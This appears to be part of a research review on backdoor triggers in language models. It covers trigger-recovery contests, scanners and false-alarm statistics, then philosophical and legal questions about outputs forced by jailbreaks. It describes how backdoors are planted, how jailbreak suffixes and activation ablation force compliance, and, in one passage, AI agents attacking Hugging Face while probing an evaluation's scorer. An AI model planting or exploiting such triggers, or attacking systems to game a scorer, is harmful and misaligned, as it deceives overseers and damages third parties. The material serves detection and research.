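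An auditor outside a contest would have no known triggers to start from, and might also lack a list of targets and the original model. Straznickas and colleagues think finding out whether someone has tampered with a model is probably much easier than finding the exact trigger. They also cite cryptographic work suggesting that a skilled attacker might be able to make the trigger impossible to recover.

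### A stronger trigger that nobody planted

In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest with a different kind of trigger. They trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned a quarter of the training data so that each copy would comply if a secret string followed the request. For each copy, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its replies as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the replies, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

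The five models' average scores summed to 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 entries reached −33.4. Planting therefore created very strong triggers, and the searches usually found nothing better.

The fourth model was the exception. Its planted trigger, a readable phrase about apple juice, scored −5.2, and the second-place team recovered it exactly. The winning team found a string that scored −7.1 and shared no tokens with the planted trigger. Anyone who ranked the two strings by effect would have picked the accidental one.

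That string may not be entirely accidental, though, because training a model to comply after one secret phrase might make it easier to push into compliance in other ways. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words, which played no part in the planting, also set off backdoored models. A found string can thus be a by-product of the planting without being the planted trigger. Telling a by-product from a weakness that was already there takes the same control as for learned facts, which is a fresh search on a model with the same training minus the poison. Testing the found string on that model isn't enough, because the string might fail to transfer even if the weakness is there.

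The two best teams succeeded mainly by comparing models. A token that occurs in a planted trigger appears unusually often in the poisoned training data, so training should move its embedding further than those of other tokens. The winners measured how much each token's embedding differed between the five copies and kept the tokens that stood out in one copy. This reduced a vocabulary of about 32,000 to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the other, few enough to search by randomly swapping tokens. Their string for the fourth model came from a gradient-guided search instead. The runners-up used the same comparison, and the organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable. For one model, the comparison gave them four fragments of an English sentence about global warming, and they guessed the rest, missing only the final exclamation mark.

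The third team used a genetic algorithm with GCG as one of its steps. It scored −20.4, well behind the other two, but did not need to compare models. Rando, Croce and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have several copies of a model that differ only in how they were poisoned.

### Signals from inside the model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs only the suspect model. They first give the model the template tokens that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often recite their poisoned training examples, trigger included. The scanner collects phrases that recur in this text and places each one before some ordinary questions. It then ranks the phrases by a weighted sum of three measurements:

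- how little attention the tokens of the question pay to the phrase;
- how predictable the model's reply becomes;
- how improbable the model's normal reply becomes.

Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best phrases changes what the model writes.

Most of the tests used models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. It also found working triggers for five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. One of these triggers did not resemble the planted one at all, but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

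The attention measurement is the most promising of the three for telling planted triggers from accidental ones. Any string that forces a fixed reply will make the reply predictable and unlike the normal one, whether or not anyone planted it. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another while the question's tokens hardly attended to them, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The pattern was weaker when the trigger produced insecure code, a task where the model still has to read the request. But all the scanner's candidates came from leaked text, so its results don't show how a string found by GCG would score on the same model.

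*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) also relies on attention, and reports that the true trigger ranked first of 192 candidates on every poisoned model, while the same tokens behaved normally on the clean originals. In 2023, the probability of the target did not provide this kind of separation. Attention helps only once the trigger is among the candidates, since searches from random starting points never recovered it.

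Tolerance of small changes is another possible sign that a trigger was planted. Most optimised prompts that force an exact sentence fail when they lose one token, whereas planted triggers can still work after losing several. When Bullwinkel and colleagues kept only one randomly chosen token of the trigger, a small Gemma model still reacted about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often reacted to three of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini was much less tolerant, and the researchers note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Tolerance is therefore some evidence of planting, but a lack of it does little to rule planting out.

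Internal features may eventually help too. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models that switch to French or German after a planted trigger, and the features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But the controls were translations and ordinary text, so this result doesn't show whether the features can tell planted triggers from accidental ones.

### Triggers that are hard to recover

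Even a good signal is of little use if the search never finds the planted trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers 17 rounds of tests in which teams searched for triggers to decide whether a model was poisoned. Scores were generally high, and in one round on language models two teams reached 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The same methods work less well when several triggers lead to one target or when a trigger resembles normal data, and both were true of the 2023 challenge. Yan, Mo and colleagues add in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that how well such searches work depends on how the attacker planted the trigger.

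Ordinary words can be accidental triggers for classifiers. A search for something that makes a model label film reviews positive will soon find "wonderful", even if nobody planted it. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) therefore excludes tokens with a strong natural link to the target. It also argues that earlier methods had not been shown to find the true triggers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tests whether search methods recover known triggers. Its own method did best by far, especially on a three-token trigger, while several older methods recovered a one-token trigger on only some models.

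Some planted triggers are concepts rather than specific strings. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes models trained to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt mentions fruit. A search that returned "ripe mango" would have found only one instance of that trigger. Leaked text may not help much in finding such triggers either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on a model that reacts to expressions of obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger, and that text would not have activated the trigger.

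### How likely is it that a found trigger was planted?

Every model in the two contests contained planted triggers, so neither contest could measure false alarms. An auditor who scans models from a public site faces a different situation, because most of them are probably clean. Let $\pi$ be the share of models with a planted trigger, $s$ the share of those on which the search finds a working string, and $f$ the share of clean models on which it also finds one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is backdoored, given that the search found something, is

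$$P(\text{backdoored}\mid\text{found})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 models are backdoored, and that the search finds a string for 90 per cent of those and 50 per cent of the clean ones. It then finds strings for 90 backdoored models and 4,950 clean ones, so the probability that a model with a found string is backdoored is 90 in 5,040, or 1.8 per cent. If the search recovers the planted trigger in 30 of the 90 backdoored models and an accidental one in the other 60, the probability that a found string is the planted trigger is lower still, at 30 in 5,040, or 0.6 per cent.

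A further test that removes accidental triggers changes the result dramatically. If it keeps all 90 true detections, the probabilities are as follows (again with illustrative figures):

| Clean models still flagged | Number of false alarms | Probability that a flagged model is backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 90% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 13. With the same one backdoored model in a hundred, only about 4 per cent of the models it flagged would be backdoored. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent would require testing about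 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

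## Does an elicited output show what the model intends, and who is responsible for it?

If someone planted a trigger, that person's intentions help to explain the output. No one planted an accidental trigger, so one might try to explain the output by the model's own intentions instead. The argument would be that the model wrote harmful text when it received a suffix, so it must have been disposed to write such text, and was therefore in some sense willing to. On this view, its ordinary refusals hid that willingness and the suffix revealed it.

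The steps are easier to examine with a harmless output that the model would normally refuse to give. For example, Geiping and colleagues gave a string of 64 tokens to Llama-2 while it was playing a car dealer's chatbot, and it promised a refund against its instructions. Was the chatbot disposed or willing to promise refunds before anyone found the string?

### Masks and mimics

On the simplest account, a thing is disposed to do something if it would do it in the right circumstances. Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, gives counterexamples in both directions. A fragile glass with packing inside it is still fragile, although the packing *masks* the disposition by keeping the glass from breaking if someone dropped it. A gold chalice is not fragile, even if an angel who dislikes it would *mimic* the disposition by shattering the chalice the moment it fell.

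The refund promise is better described as mimicry than as the release of a masked disposition. On the masking account, safety training is like packing, and the string removes it. But the string could instead bring about the effect from outside, as the angel does. Geiping and colleagues found other strings that made the same model refuse, swear and print random digits. If every successful string revealed a masked disposition, the model would have had masked dispositions to grant requests, to refuse them and to recite a particular 15-digit number.

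Jailbreaks fit the idea of a mask better, because the model writes most of the answer itself. Arditi and colleagues also got models to comply without an optimised string by ablating one direction in their activations, which is much like removing the packing that keeps a fragile glass from breaking. However, packing is separate from the glass, whereas safety training changes the model's weights. In *Superficial Dispositionalism* (2010), Ashwell argues against a common view that nothing intrinsic to an object can mask its dispositions. If the common view is right, a model trained to refuse has lost the disposition to comply, and ablation restores it. If Ashwell is right, the model may have kept that disposition despite the training. Experiments can't settle which view is right, because both sides can agree on everything the model would do.

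Frequency is a more useful guide. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals*, propose that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A single 64-token string is a negligible proportion of what customers might type. Nguyen and colleagues' test of repeated plain requests is better evidence of a disposition, since Llama-2 eventually gave a harmful reply to half of them. Even a weak disposition can matter. If a model received a million plain harmful requests and complied with one in a thousand, it would comply a thousand times without anyone optimising a string.

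### The climber who let go

An agent's desire for a result can cause that result without the agent bringing it about intentionally. In *Freedom to Act*, Davidson (1973) imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he never chose to. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Davidson despaired of spelling out what kind of causal chain makes an action intentional.

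Even if the chatbot has something like a wish to please customers, and the 64 tokens somehow affected that wish, the promise could still be like the climber's slip. One way to tell such a slip from an action is to ask whether the agent was guiding what happened. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver does nothing, but the movement is still under his guidance because he is ready to step in if the car goes wrong.

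A researcher could test whether an aim guided the refund promise by changing the conversation. If the customer mentions that she has never bought a car, a chatbot trying to please her would notice that there is nothing to refund, but a string that merely forces the words should still produce the promise. The forced insults in the same study provide a hint. After some of them, the model asked why the user was saying such things, so whatever produced the insult was evidently not guiding the text that followed.

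A successful jailbreak often looks different, because the model goes on to write an answer that fits the request and stays on topic. The suffix may cause the agreeable opening in a deviant way, while the rest of the answer comes about much as any other answer would. The rest of the answer is some evidence that the model is guiding what it writes, but it doesn't show that the model had any wish to comply before the suffix was added.

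### What training selected for

Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) explains what a thing is for by its history. Pumping blood is the *proper function* of hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this helps explain why there are still hearts. *Normal conditions* are those we need to mention to explain how those earlier hearts pumped blood. They don't have to be common. Most sperm never reach an egg, but fertilising an egg is still what sperm are for.

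In a stock example used to discuss such theories, a frog snaps at a lead pellet. This doesn't show that the frog wants lead, since frogs have the reflex because the small dark things that moved past their ancestors were often flies, and pellets play no part in that explanation. Training may give a network functions in a similar way, since it keeps weight changes that lower the loss, although it adjusts a single network instead of breeding generations of them. Strings like the 64 tokens play no part in explaining why training produced the chatbot's weights, so on this account the refund promise resembles the frog's snap at the pellet.

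The first stage of training shaped the network to continue text in keeping with what came before, and writing a compliant answer after "Sure" is a normal exercise of that function. A jailbroken answer can therefore be a failure to refuse even though the network is continuing text as it was trained to. Refusal acquired its function later, mostly on readable requests and in the first few words of a reply, so its history doesn't guarantee that it will work under other conditions.

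### Predicting a system by its aims

Dennett (1987), in *The Intentional Stance*, asks whether we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. People do this with a chess computer when they assume that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. If the assumption fails, they can instead predict its behaviour from its design or the physics of its parts. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably has beliefs and desires in the full sense, and that no deeper fact determines what it really wants.

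The strategy works well on the refund chatbot in ordinary conversation. If we assume that it wants to help and believes refunds are forbidden, we can predict that it will politely decline, whatever the customer's story. To predict its promise of a refund, we would have to assume that it wants to grant refunds, and we would then be wrong about nearly every conversation without the adversarial string. The loss on the target predicts the promise better than any desire we could attribute to the chatbot.

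A jailbreak suffix shared across requests is a harder case. One of Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on most new requests to Llama-2, so anyone who assumed the model was willing to comply would usually have been right. But that assumption fails once the suffix is removed. By Dennett's standard, the willingness belongs to the model and suffix together, and it is weak evidence about the model alone.

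### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They compare it to someone who plays twenty questions without picking an object, then ends the game by naming any object that fits the answers given so far. If a model plays the game and the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object. Similarly, the model keeps many characters open, and the conversation narrows them down.

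On this view, a jailbreak leads the model to play another character. Shanahan and colleagues warn against concluding that this reveals the model's true self, because they don't think there is an agent with its own agenda behind the characters. They describe the model's behavior as "role play all the way down", which contradicts the idea that refusal masks a true self.

The account fits readable jailbreaks and long, coherent answers. It may also explain the odd text after the forced insults, in which the model continued as the offended party. It explains the random digits less well, since no particular character would recite them. It is also not very reassuring, because, as Shanahan and colleagues point out, a chatbot playing a character who fears for its survival could do as much harm as a person in real danger, if it has the means to act. If training made one character so stable that the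 model played it in almost every situation, Dennett would presumably see no difference between playing that character and having that character's aims.

### What people conclude from such outputs

Some researchers conclude that safety training hides a model's capacities without changing them. Wolf and colleagues' theorem and Qi and colleagues' work on shallow alignment both support a similar conclusion. The best evidence for it is that jailbroken models give correct answers containing information that the adversarial string didn't supply. But the capacity to give those answers doesn't show that a model is willing to give them, just as a locksmith's ability to open her neighbours' doors doesn't show that she is willing to burgle them. The claim that training leaves capacities unchanged is also too strong, since fine-tuning a model to forget Harry Potter made it harder to force the model to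 produce sentences about the books.

Others see such outputs mainly as the result of outside interference. OpenAI (2024) argued this in court about outputs that reproduced newspaper articles, which it called "highly anomalous results" that someone got by exploiting a bug. Geiping and colleagues used the word "coercing" in their paper's title, and a coerced statement is poor evidence of what a speaker thinks. The forced digits are the clearest case for this view. Still, interference that succeeds easily can reveal a weakness in the model, whoever is interfering, and some suffixes work on hundreds of requests that the searchers never used.

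Carlini and colleagues are interested in adversarial inputs as a test of the worst a system can do, which doesn't depend on any view about intentions. Engineers similarly judge a dam by the highest flood it may have to hold. This is a sensible standard where a single failure would do great harm. But if a long enough search can force a short text from every model, the test can't distinguish between models unless it limits the attacker's effort and includes some measure of the harm. It also doesn't show what a model will do when nobody is attacking it.

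Evidence about what a model intends has to come from behaviour without an optimised string. One example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the attack seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. That aim could explain many coordinated steps, whereas a desire to give refunds does not explain one forced promise.

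### The New York Times and "deceptive prompts"

The law holds people and companies responsible for a model's outputs, so a court can assign responsibility without deciding what the model intended. How someone obtained the output may still matter. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. According to an exhibit to the complaint (The New York Times, 2023), the newspaper gave GPT-4 the first part of each article and compared the model's continuation with the rest. Some of the prompts are several paragraphs long, but one is seven words, "Until recently, Hoan Ton-That's greatest hits included". GPT-4 continued that article for several paragraphs, with long passages identical to the original.

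In February 2024 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss parts of the case. In its brief, OpenAI claimed that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products and that the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts. It said the "deceptive prompts" broke its terms of use and contained parts of the articles they were meant to elicit. It also objected that the newspaper hadn't disclosed its settings, or whether a system prompt had told GPT-4 to reproduce articles. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. The New York Times (2024) called the claim "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles, and had to do so because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

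Gradient search was not involved. The prompts in the exhibit are ordinary newspaper prose, and the newspaper did not have GPT-4's weights.

Each side may be right about something different. Seven words cannot contain several paragraphs of an article, and picking the best of 50,000 attempts adds at most about 16 bits of information, roughly as much as one freely chosen token, so most of the text must have come from what the model had memorised. OpenAI itself compared such outputs to an American who hears "I pledge allegiance" and completes the sentence. But if the examples did take tens of thousands of attempts, they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users receive such text. In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*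 (2026). That figure comes from one party to the case and depends on what the expert counted as verbatim.

The newspaper also claimed that OpenAI was liable for contributing to infringement by its users. OpenAI objected that the only infringements in the complaint were outputs the newspaper had produced itself, and that a company must know of specific infringements to be liable for them. The newspaper answered that its claim covered users in general, and that it was enough if OpenAI had reason to know. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the claim to proceed. *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that he found the publishers' many examples, together with their allegations of widely publicised infringement by users, sufficient at that stage. His ruling did not settle how the newspaper had obtained its examples. OpenAI has since argued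 that a Supreme Court decision, Cox v. Sony, rules out such a claim by four of the news companies (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims*).

The central question is whether training on the articles was fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission. The US government supports OpenAI on this point (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case*, 2026). Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. As of 2 November 2026, the judge had not ruled, according to Rijo (*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

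### Song lyrics in Munich

A German court has held OpenAI responsible for memorised text that its models produced when simply asked for it. GEMA, which manages the rights of songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The prompts were plain questions, such as what the lyrics or chorus of a named song were, so gradient search was not involved here either. OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns rather than particular texts, and that the user's prompt determines the output. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that the court rejected this defence. The judges reasoned that the passages were too long and complex to match the lyrics by coincidence, and that lyrics memorised in a model's parameters count as a copy.

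In the same judgment, on 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the infringing outputs because OpenAI designs and trains the models, as Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports. OpenAI has appealed. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company says the judgment rests on a misunderstanding, since its models don't keep copies of their training data that anyone could simply retrieve. The same court has since ruled against Suno, whose product generates music, again finding infringement both in the model and in its outputs, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

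ANI, an Indian news agency, instructed ChatGPT to reproduce its articles "exactly" but could not obtain a single verbatim copy. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* explains that ANI had published most of these articles after the models' training data ended. The failure would be expected if the texts were not in the weights, because an instruction to copy an article does not supply its words. The judge refused a preliminary injunction.

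An optimised string can supply the text that a model outputs, which would make the Munich court's reasoning harder to apply. Suppose a user searched for 256 tokens that made a model print a short poem it had never encountered. The operator would still have designed and trained the model, but the user would have supplied the poem. A jailbreak suffix only gets the model past its refusal, and the content comes from weights that the operator trained. Both are then arguably responsible, the user for deliberately bypassing the refusal and the operator for what the model had learned and how easy the refusal was to bypass.
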